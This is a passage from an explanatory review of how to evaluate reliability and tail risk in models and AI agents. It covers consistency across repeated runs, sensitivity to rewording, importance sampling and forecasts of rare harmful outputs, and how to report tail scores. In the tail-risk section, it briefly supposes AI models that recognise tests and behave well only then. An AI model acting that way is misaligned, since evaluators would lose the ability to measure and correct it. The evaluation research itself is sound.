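where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on task $t$. It is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. With the true success rates in the formula, the uniform agent scores 0.36 and the all-or-nothing agent 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the metric makes sense only alongside accuracy. Five runs also flatter an inconsistent agent. On a task with a true success rate of 80%, the expected score from five runs is 0.49 instead of 0.36.

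Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases, despite large gains in accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already solved. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

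Other properties improved more. The agents' confidence matched their success rates more closely, and the newest models broke fewer rules. But on GAIA, the agents got no better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their correct ones, and some recent models got worse.

The predictability part of the overall score should rise with accuracy even if nothing else changes. It is measured as 1 minus the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between stated confidence and the result. An agent that always states its average accuracy $a$ as its confidence scores $1 - a(1-a)$, which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. This makes the nearly flat trend on GAIA more striking. The τ-bench results are less precise, since each of the 26 tasks accounts for 3.8 percentage points of accuracy.

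Rabanser and colleagues used one agent program per benchmark, and other programs could give different results. They also set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so much of the variation they measured came from sources such as rounding and server load. Agents running at a higher temperature could be less consistent. They left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare but catastrophic action.

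### When tools fail

*Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of 300 tasks, shows more clearly how often agents succeed on some attempts but not others. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models three times on each task and counted an attempt as passed if it scored above 0.75. The table, calculated from the published pass@3 and pass^3, sorts the 199 office-workflow and dialogue tasks by how many of the three attempts passed.

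| Model | Average score | Passed all three | Passed one or two | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4 | 70.4% | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.4 | 67.8% | 15.1% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 60.3% | 18.1% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3 | 57.8% | 25.1% | 17.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.3 | 37.2% | 31.6% | 31.2% |

Sonnet and Gemini failed all three attempts on the same share of tasks, so their pass@3 scores are equal. But Gemini had mixed results on a quarter of tasks, compared with 15% for Sonnet. Sonnet has the best average and Opus the best pass^3, though the 2.6-point gap between them in pass^3 is about five tasks and could be chance. Three attempts are too few to show that an agent cannot do a task, since an agent with a 50% success rate on a task has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three.

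More computation can make an agent more consistent. On the workflow tasks, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget (how much it may write while working out an answer) from low to high increased its pass^3 by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7 points.

Ye and colleagues then made the tools unreliable. Each call to a simulated service had a set probability of failing, from 0 to 60%. A failed call returned a "too many requests" error or a server error, or responded 2 to 4 seconds late. They give detailed results for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5-Turbo. As the failure rate rose, pass@3 stayed nearly flat while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Opus was the most robust, with its pass^3 falling from 70.8% to 56.5% at the highest failure rate.

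They conclude that tool failures reduce consistency much more than peak capability. Some of this difference follows from how the metrics are calculated. Suppose an agent's success rate on every task drops from 90% to 85%. That change alone lowers its pass@3 from 99.9% to 99.7% and its pass^3 from 73% to 61%. The scoring adds to the effect, because an attempt's score includes the share of failing tools that the agent later got to work. Every attempt gets full marks for this part when no failures are injected, so an agent that completes the task equally well with injected failures can still receive a lower score.

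The same arithmetic helps explain why Rabanser and colleagues found most models close to the maximum on robustness to faulty tools. They divided accuracy under faults by ordinary accuracy. In the example, that ratio is 85/90 = 0.94, which looks like a minor loss. They also tested only one fault probability, 20%. The results suggest that agents usually find a way around a broken tool, but pass^3 is the more useful number when even one failed attempt would be a serious problem.

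In ReliabilityBench, Gupta combined tool failures with reworded instructions, but used only 20 tasks, two attempts per condition and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% after changes such as paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Gupta also compared ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, with Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reviews its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 tool failures and Reflexion from 35 of 52. This difference is within the range of chance, so it only weakly supports his conclusion that simpler designs cope better. He also claims that single-attempt success overstates reliability by 20% to 40%, but the largest gap between one-attempt and two-attempt success in his tables is 12.5 percentage points.

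### The worst wording

To test how well a model handles rewording, an evaluator can write several versions of each request and record the lowest score. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, with models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a varied set, and the researchers corrected them by hand so that all were fluent and kept the meaning. A GPT-4 model then judged each answer against a reference answer, also written by a GPT-4 model. The scores below are estimated chances of winning that comparison, averaged over all requests.

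| Model | Original wording | Average of 11 wordings | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 39.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |

The larger Llama model had a higher average score than the smaller one, but its scores varied slightly more between wordings. It also wasn't possible to draw up a list of bad wordings to avoid, because the models rarely shared a worst wording. The Llama models all had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and across all seven models the figure was close to zero.

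Noise in the answers or the judging can make the worst of eleven wordings look worse than it is, as it can with the lowest of twenty group scores. An evaluator can allow for this by running each wording several times, picking the worst on half of the runs and scoring it on the other half. The worst-wording score also describes a user who happens to use the worst wording for every request, whereas someone whose requests resemble a random choice among the paraphrases gets the average score.

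Newer models still react to wording, but the evidence is about averages. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each agent task. Sensitivity to these paraphrases differed substantially between models, and the latest ones showed modest improvements. Their metric is

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}},\, 1\right).$$

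If a paraphrase makes an agent fail on some tasks and succeed on an equal number of others, the ratio stays at 1, so it can miss sensitivity that a worst-wording score would find. The ratio can also overstate sensitivity, because it is capped at 1 and chance can therefore only lower the score of an agent that ignores wording. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that language models answer consistently on tasks they have mastered, which fits with this modest progress. Neither study repeats the worst-of-eleven measurement on current models, so it is unclear how much of the 2024 gap remains.

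Users can vary as well as their requests. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers different personalities. On one task, an agent's pass rate was 50% with one personality and 100% with another. They ran only 19 simulations across five tasks and four personalities, too few to tell whether personality caused the difference.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

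Some outputs are so harmful that even a very low probability matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. On average, it produces one harmful answer a day.

Researchers gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without using any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table compares a single answer, made by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

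| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also changed a ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 answers per request, and less safe after that.

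The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer has a 63% chance of at least one flag per request. Judges also miss violations. In Claw-Eval, a language-model judge that could read the whole transcript and the grading rules still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grading system caught.

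Sampling answers until harmful ones appear is slow. At a probability of one in 10,000, 500 samples contain no harmful answer 95% of the time, and an estimate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers much more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change:

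$$\hat Q(c) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $c$ is the request, $x_i$ is an answer sampled from the altered model, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The original and altered models give that answer with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples, its relative standard error would be about 4.5%.

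Real answers don't all have the same weight, so the error is larger in practice. The ideal altered model would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original does. Angell and colleagues approximate it by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with unsafe answers. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers but makes them less like the original model's. To limit the mismatch, they blend the altered model's word probabilities with the original's and can switch back to the original after the opening words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

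The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for milder faults, such as flattering the user or making up facts. But the comparison could only include requests for which 10,000 direct samples included at least one harmful answer. Some published estimates are far lower, down to 5 × 10⁻¹², and direct sampling can't check them.

The main danger is a harmful answer that the original model gives occasionally but the altered version almost never gives. Such an answer would have a very large weight, but a few hundred samples would probably not include it. Most individual estimates would therefore be too low, although the formula is still right on average over many repetitions. Angell and colleagues didn't test reasoning models or conversations of several turns. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators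 of commercial models usually lack.

Another model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording. Some of that rise could be noise, because the worst rewording is the one with the highest of 25 estimates, but sampling directly from the worst rewordings gave results that agreed with the estimates. A low probability for one phrasing is therefore poor evidence about a request that thousands of people will phrase in their own way.

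### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Even a perfect estimate for each tested request leaves out untested requests. If a share $F$ of requests has a probability of harm no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests has a higher probability is $1 - F^n$. For example, if one request in 1,000 is above the threshold, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new requests include at least one.

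Angell and colleagues used this formula on 30% of their rewordings and accurately predicted the worst requests in the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, however, so most of the "unseen" requests were rewordings of requests in the 30%. Results for requests on new subjects would be harder to predict.

The formula also needs some tested requests above the threshold. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the tested range with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of harm that only one request in $n$ exceeds. They assume that for large $n$

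$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-s},$$

where $C$ and $s$ are constants. On suitable scales this is a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third in magnitude. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A small error in the starting probabilities grows as the forecast extends to more requests. If the second probability is really 1 in 20,000, the forecast for the riskiest request in 100,000 drops to about 1 in 160.

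Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous information to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

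Most tests used the calculated probability of one particular harmful text, or of a keyword in it, because repeated sampling would have taken too much computation. This can understate the risk, since a model can give the same information in many other wordings. Importance sampling could provide better inputs to the forecast.

Forecasts of this kind extend a test only to a larger number of similar requests. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and that people trying to misuse the model don't adapt to its answers. If a new group of users brings requests with a heavier tail, the fitted line no longer applies. The researchers suggest using data from a trial release to reduce the mismatch, but note that this doesn't account for changes over time.

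### Estimating risk without a failing case

Importance sampling needs examples of the bad output, and the forecasts need requests with a measurable chance of producing it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the risk without examples of failure. It addresses models that almost never behave catastrophically, possibly because they recognise tests and behave well in them, so that billions of trials might not produce a failure.

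The proposal joins the model to a detector, a second network that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action. The evaluator describes the distribution of inputs, then approximates how each layer in turn transforms it, through to the detector's output. The estimated probability of a catastrophic action is the probability of a 1 under the final distribution.

Suppose the detector reacts only when a model's internal representation is extreme in 20 directions at once, and the evaluator finds that each happens 1% of the time. If the evaluator treats them as independent, the estimated probability is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, calculated without observing a single failure. But if one hidden cause makes all 20 extreme together, the true probability is 1%.

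The simplest version describes each layer's activations by a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances. This can make estimates of tail probabilities very inaccurate. For example, when a common network operation that replaces negative values with zero is applied to a standard normal input, the output exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. A normal distribution with the same mean (0.40) and standard deviation (0.58) gives a probability of about 0.0004%, which is over 300 times too low. Further layers can add to the error.

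Another version describes activations as sums of independent features and learns each layer's features from those of the previous layer. But its training objective rewards an accurate description of typical behaviour, so the description may leave out a feature that matters only in a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center calls the choice of a better objective a major open question, and reports that its methods have not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

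## Misreadings of tail scores, and what to report

An evaluator can estimate a tail score correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A tail score can be bad because some labels are wrong or because some cases are impossible for any model to get right, and retraining fixes neither problem.

### Bad labels

Averaging losses within segments doesn't remove the effect of label errors if one segment has worse labels than the others. Suppose that 15% of one hospital's labels are wrong in a two-class task, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A model with a true error rate of 5% there will have a measured error rate of 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.5%, and a model with a true rate of 15% will have a measured rate of 25.5%. The hospital can end up in the tail for both models, and the second model's error rate will appear to be 1.4 times the first's when it is actually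 three times as high.

Bad labels typically make very different models fail on the same cases. Unpredictable cases have the same effect, as may have happened with the warfarin patients, so someone has to check the labels. Checking only the model's errors makes the model look better than it is, because this misses wrong labels that the model happened to match. A fairer check mixes tail cases with a random sample of the rest and hides both the old label and the model's answer from the checkers. If they can't answer a case from the input alone, the evaluator can count it separately.

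*DORO* (2021) proposes an automatic remedy for training that sets aside the hardest share ε of cases and takes the worst case over the rest. The user must set ε to at least the share of bad data, which is usually unknown, but too large an ε discards real failures. Setting aside the worst 10% of the ten bus predictions removes the 37-minute error and leaves 5 minutes as the largest. This helps if a faulty sensor recorded the 37 minutes, but not if a passenger really waited that long. Later work, such as *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), continues to study guarantees for worst-case training with corrupted data.

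### Hard groups and badly served groups

The group with the highest loss is not necessarily the one the model serves worst. Suppose a model errs on 12% of patients at a clinic that runs full blood tests, where the best possible model would err on 4%. At a second clinic, which records only age and symptoms, the model errs on 24% and the best possible model would err on 22%. The second clinic has the worse score, but a better model could remove 8 points of error at the first clinic and only 2 at the second. To reduce its error further, the second clinic would need to run more tests.

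A group's log loss depends on how common the outcome is, even before a model learns anything about individuals. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, studied predictions of death in hospital, which occurred in 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 and 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave every patient their age group's rate would have a log loss of about 0.037 for the younger group and 0.171 for the older. The trained model's losses also mostly followed the groups' death rates. AUROC ranked the groups differently, with the youngest adults, who had few deaths, tied with the oldest for the lowest value, at 0.73.

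The simplest remedy is to subtract the loss of this constant prediction from each group's loss. It takes more work to subtract an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, which gives the excess loss. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimate that minimum separately for groups of patients who have had different tests. They hold out one fold of a group's data, use cross-validation on the rest to choose among several simple models, and score the chosen model on the held-out fold. They repeat this for every fold, average the losses, and subtract a margin for noise, because too high an estimate would hide part of the group's excess loss.

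When a group is small, the margin can cancel most of the estimate. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, it lowered the estimated minimum from 0.237 to 0.027, which added 0.21 to the hospital's apparent excess loss. An evaluator should therefore report the raw loss and the reference value as well as the difference.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect real-world disparities. If some kinds of people are less likely to be included in the data, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the evaluator states how that selection works.

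### Shifts that will not happen

The worst-case mix of cases that produces a tail average may never occur. Model B's error rate reaches 82% only if every case comes from its tenth segment. If that segment's share has stayed between 6% and 14% for five years, B's average error has stayed between 6.8% and 13.2%. An evaluator can report that range beside the tail score and use the same five years of records to decide which attributes may shift.

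Duchi and Namkoong saw a mild form of this problem when they trained models to do well in the worst case. The training did not always help much on their shifted test data, and they suspect that this data differed from the worst case they had trained for.

One suggestion is to use variation in the available data to decide how much shift to prepare for. One method sorts the training data into five groups by outcome, holds back a fifth of each, and picks the setting whose model does best on its worst group. Another tunes the setting on a small extra dataset from a group known to be harder than average. In a simulation, 100 examples from the harder group were enough to choose a model that also did well on a much rarer group.

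### Picking the tail share after the results

Two hypothetical models both average 10% error. One, the narrow-failure model, errs on 86% of cases in a segment that makes up 5% of the data, and on 6% elsewhere. The other, the broad-failure model, errs on 34% of cases in a segment that makes up 20% of the data, and on 4% elsewhere.

| Tail share | Narrow-failure model | Broad-failure model |
|---|---|---|
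| 5% | 86% | 34% |
| 10% | 46% | 34% |
| 20% | 26% | 34% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The curves cross at a tail share of about 14%, so someone who prefers the narrow-failure model can report the worst 20%, and someone who prefers the other model can report the worst 10%. Both shares sound reasonable. When a report gives a single tail share without a reason, a reader can suspect that it was chosen to favor one model.

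The remedy is to write down the share before scoring the models and to publish the whole curve. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for a learning system, has a similar rule in its test protocol, which forbids normalising results by a scale chosen after seeing them and calls for the mean, median, upper quantiles, the worst preregistered subgroup and a confidence interval. The grouping and the metric also need to be written down beforehand, since *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that fairness assessments changed with the metric, the decision threshold and the definition of the groups.

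### What a better tail costs

Improving the tail makes the average worse when a model has to make the same prediction for groups it can't tell apart. Suppose the true value is near 0 for 90% of cases and near 10 for the rest. Predicting 1 gives the lowest average squared error. Leaving out noise, the squared error is then 1 for the large group and 81 for the small one, or 9 on average. Predicting 5 minimizes the worst group's error. Both groups then have a squared error of 25, so the worst group's error falls from 81 to 25 while the average rises from 9 to 25.

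Duchi and Namkoong prove that training on the tail average moves from the first kind of answer to the second as the tail share shrinks. They also describe cases with no trade-off. If a linear model is correct and its noise is symmetric with a single peak, the same coefficients minimize both the average loss and the tail average.

The main test of the trade-off used images of digits. Most of the training images were handwritten and up to 10% were typed, with no labels to distinguish the two. Compared with ordinary training, worst-case training lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. On typed digits, it usually lowered the error rate by 1 to 2 points, and by about 8 points for the digit 9 in one mixture. With 1% typed digits in training, the typed error rate fell from 6.0% to 5.2%. With that gain and a 0.2-point loss on handwritten digits, typed digits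 would have to make up about 19% of the images in use before worst-case training lowered the overall error rate.

The trade-off between average and tail performance looked different in the other two experiments. In predicting violent crime in US communities, worst-case training greatly reduced the largest errors, while the median error stayed about the same or rose slightly. In recognising 120 breeds of dog, it raised the share of images of the hardest breed with the right answer among the top five guesses from 3% to 17%. The share across all breeds also rose, from 28% to 38%. Duchi and Namkoong think worst-case training may have reduced overfitting, so the dog experiment is poor evidence about the trade-off.

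### The comparison on patient subpopulations

Pfohl and colleagues tested whether such gains appear in hospital data. They used records of 212,140 patients from Stanford, and of 21,139 and 30,680 patients from two intensive-care databases. The five tasks were to predict death in hospital in each database and, for the Stanford patients, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, and compared ordinary training on everyone with four alternatives:

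- a separate model for each group
- training batches with equal numbers from each group
- choosing the model with the best score in its worst group
- five versions of training that put more weight on groups with poor results

None of them consistently improved the overall score, the worst group's score or the scores of the separate groups. On the intensive-care data, ordinary training was best on all three. There were exceptions elsewhere. For example, training on balanced batches improved how well predicted risks of death matched actual rates for Black patients at Stanford.

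The third alternative is the most relevant to an evaluator because it uses a worst-group score to choose among models. For predicting deaths at Stanford, choosing by worst-group AUROC raised the overall AUROC by about 0.007 but did not improve the worst group's. All the test data came from the same sources as the training data, so this result doesn't show which model would have performed best after a shift.

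One likely reason for the result is that the models could fit one group with little harm to their predictions for others. The Stanford models were flexible, had plenty of data, and included age, sex and race among their inputs. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit might be greater with smaller datasets or simpler models, and that small groups made some estimates too imprecise to detect improvements. They advise collecting more data from the groups for which models perform badly, or recording new information that makes those groups' outcomes easier to predict.

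Later work suggests that targeting the worst group may help under some conditions, but the evidence is mixed. Konti and colleagues trained a shared model to reduce the largest excess loss. In one test on a US health survey, they gave each of three groups a separate set of features. The groups' estimated minimum losses were 0.323, 0.251 and 0.285. The shared model's worst excess loss was 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for the alternatives, though its advantage over separate models was not statistically significant. In another test, they gave separate features to four hospitals with 920 patients in total. The shared model's worst excess loss was 0.219, higher than the 0.178 to 0.201 of the alternatives. They suspect the cause was unreliable estimates of the minimum losses for the smallest hospitals.

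In the survey result, the trained models' worst-group losses were between 0.59 and 0.70, about twice the estimated minimums. Predicting the overall disease rate of 10.5% for everyone would give an average loss of only about 0.34. The trained models and the estimated minimums may therefore not be comparable, for instance if training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome.

### Choosing between a better average and a better tail

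Suppose model C has an average error rate of 8% and a rate of 60% in its tail, while model D has 10% and 20%. (These are new models, unrelated to the earlier C and D.) One way to choose is to give the tail a weight $t$ and the average the rest:

$$\text{score} = (1-t)\times\text{average} + t\times\text{tail average}.$$

C scores $8 + 52t$ and D scores $10 + 10t$, in percentage points. D is better when $42t > 2$, which means $t$ is above about 4.8%. This threshold is the gap in the averages divided by the sum of that gap and the gap in the tail scores, 2/(2 + 40).

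Such a low threshold seems to favour D, but someone still has to justify $t$. If conditions switch between the usual mix and a mix of only tail cases, and each day has the same number of cases, $t$ is the share of the year spent in the tail-only mix. D is then better if the tail-only mix lasts more than about 17 days a year.

A hospital manager can probably judge a statement about harm or the size of the tail more easily than a bare value of $t$. Suppose the tail is the same tenth of cases for both models. Outside it, C errs on 2.2% of cases and D on 8.9%. D then does less harm overall if an error in the tail is more than 1.5 times as harmful as one elsewhere. If all errors are equally harmful, D is better once the tail grows from 10% of cases to more than about 14%.

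The threshold is also uncertain. With 2,000 test cases, the 2-point gap in averages has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 3.8 points if the two models' errors are unrelated. If the tail gap is exactly 40 points, that interval puts the threshold between 0.5% and 8.7%. Testing both models on the same cases usually narrows the interval, because chance variation in how hard the cases are affects both models.

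A single combined score also hides which groups gain and which lose. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses a planner who puts explicit weights on two groups' losses. Near the best model for those weights, a small estimation error barely changes the weighted total but can noticeably help one group and harm the other. Reports should therefore give the average and tail scores separately, even when $t$ determines the choice of model.

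Sometimes nobody needs to choose $t$. A rule that no tenth of cases may have an error rate above 30% eliminates C. If staff can recognise tail cases in advance, they can use D for those and C for the rest, which gives an average error rate of 0.9 × 2.2% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 4%.

### What to report

Current safety benchmarks often leave out information needed for these decisions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of passes and failures, typically without a confidence interval. Only 34% included a statement of which risks they did not cover. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

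They ask benchmark authors to document blind spots, quantify uncertainty, justify any severity scale and allow a safety margin between test results and expected performance in use. They also want failure rates weighted by how often each kind of request occurs. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 15.2% of test requests for sexual content and 2.2% of those about self-harm. These categories made up 5.93% and 0.05% of real requests, so the estimated rates of unrefused requests are about 0.9% and 0.001% of all requests. (The paper gives 0.12% for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.) Severity needs to be reported separately because a rare but severe harm barely affects an average weighted by actual use.

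The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, since it requires high-risk systems to be robust but sets no metrics or thresholds. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, found that the one robustness standard the EU had adopted by then gave only a general overview of methods for neural networks. They want standards to require developers to state which aspect of performance must stay stable, which changes it must withstand and how large a drop is tolerable. Because the answers differ between uses, they propose a separate list of relevant changes for each field, such as healthcare, under a common set of principles.

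The table shows a minimum report for C and D, assuming 2,000 test cases in ten equal segments, with the same segment worst for both models and equal error rates in the other nine. The evaluator identified the worst segment on separate data to avoid selection bias.

| Item | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, with 95% interval | 8% (6.8–9.2%) | 10% (8.7–11.3%) |
| Unit | region | region |
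| Tail average at shares of 50%, 20% and 10% | 14%, 31%, 60% | 11%, 14%, 20% |
| Cases in the 10% tail | 200 | 200 |
| 95% interval for the 10% tail | 53–67% | 14–26% |
| Robustness certificate α* at a limit of 30% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Shifts not covered | new regions, changes within a region | new regions, changes within a region |

A developer who plans to retrain the model should report how much the scores vary across training runs. For language models and agents, the report should also include the number of attempts per task and the prompt wordings tested. A sentence on how many tail labels someone checked, and what they found, lets readers tell whether the tail reflects the model or the data.
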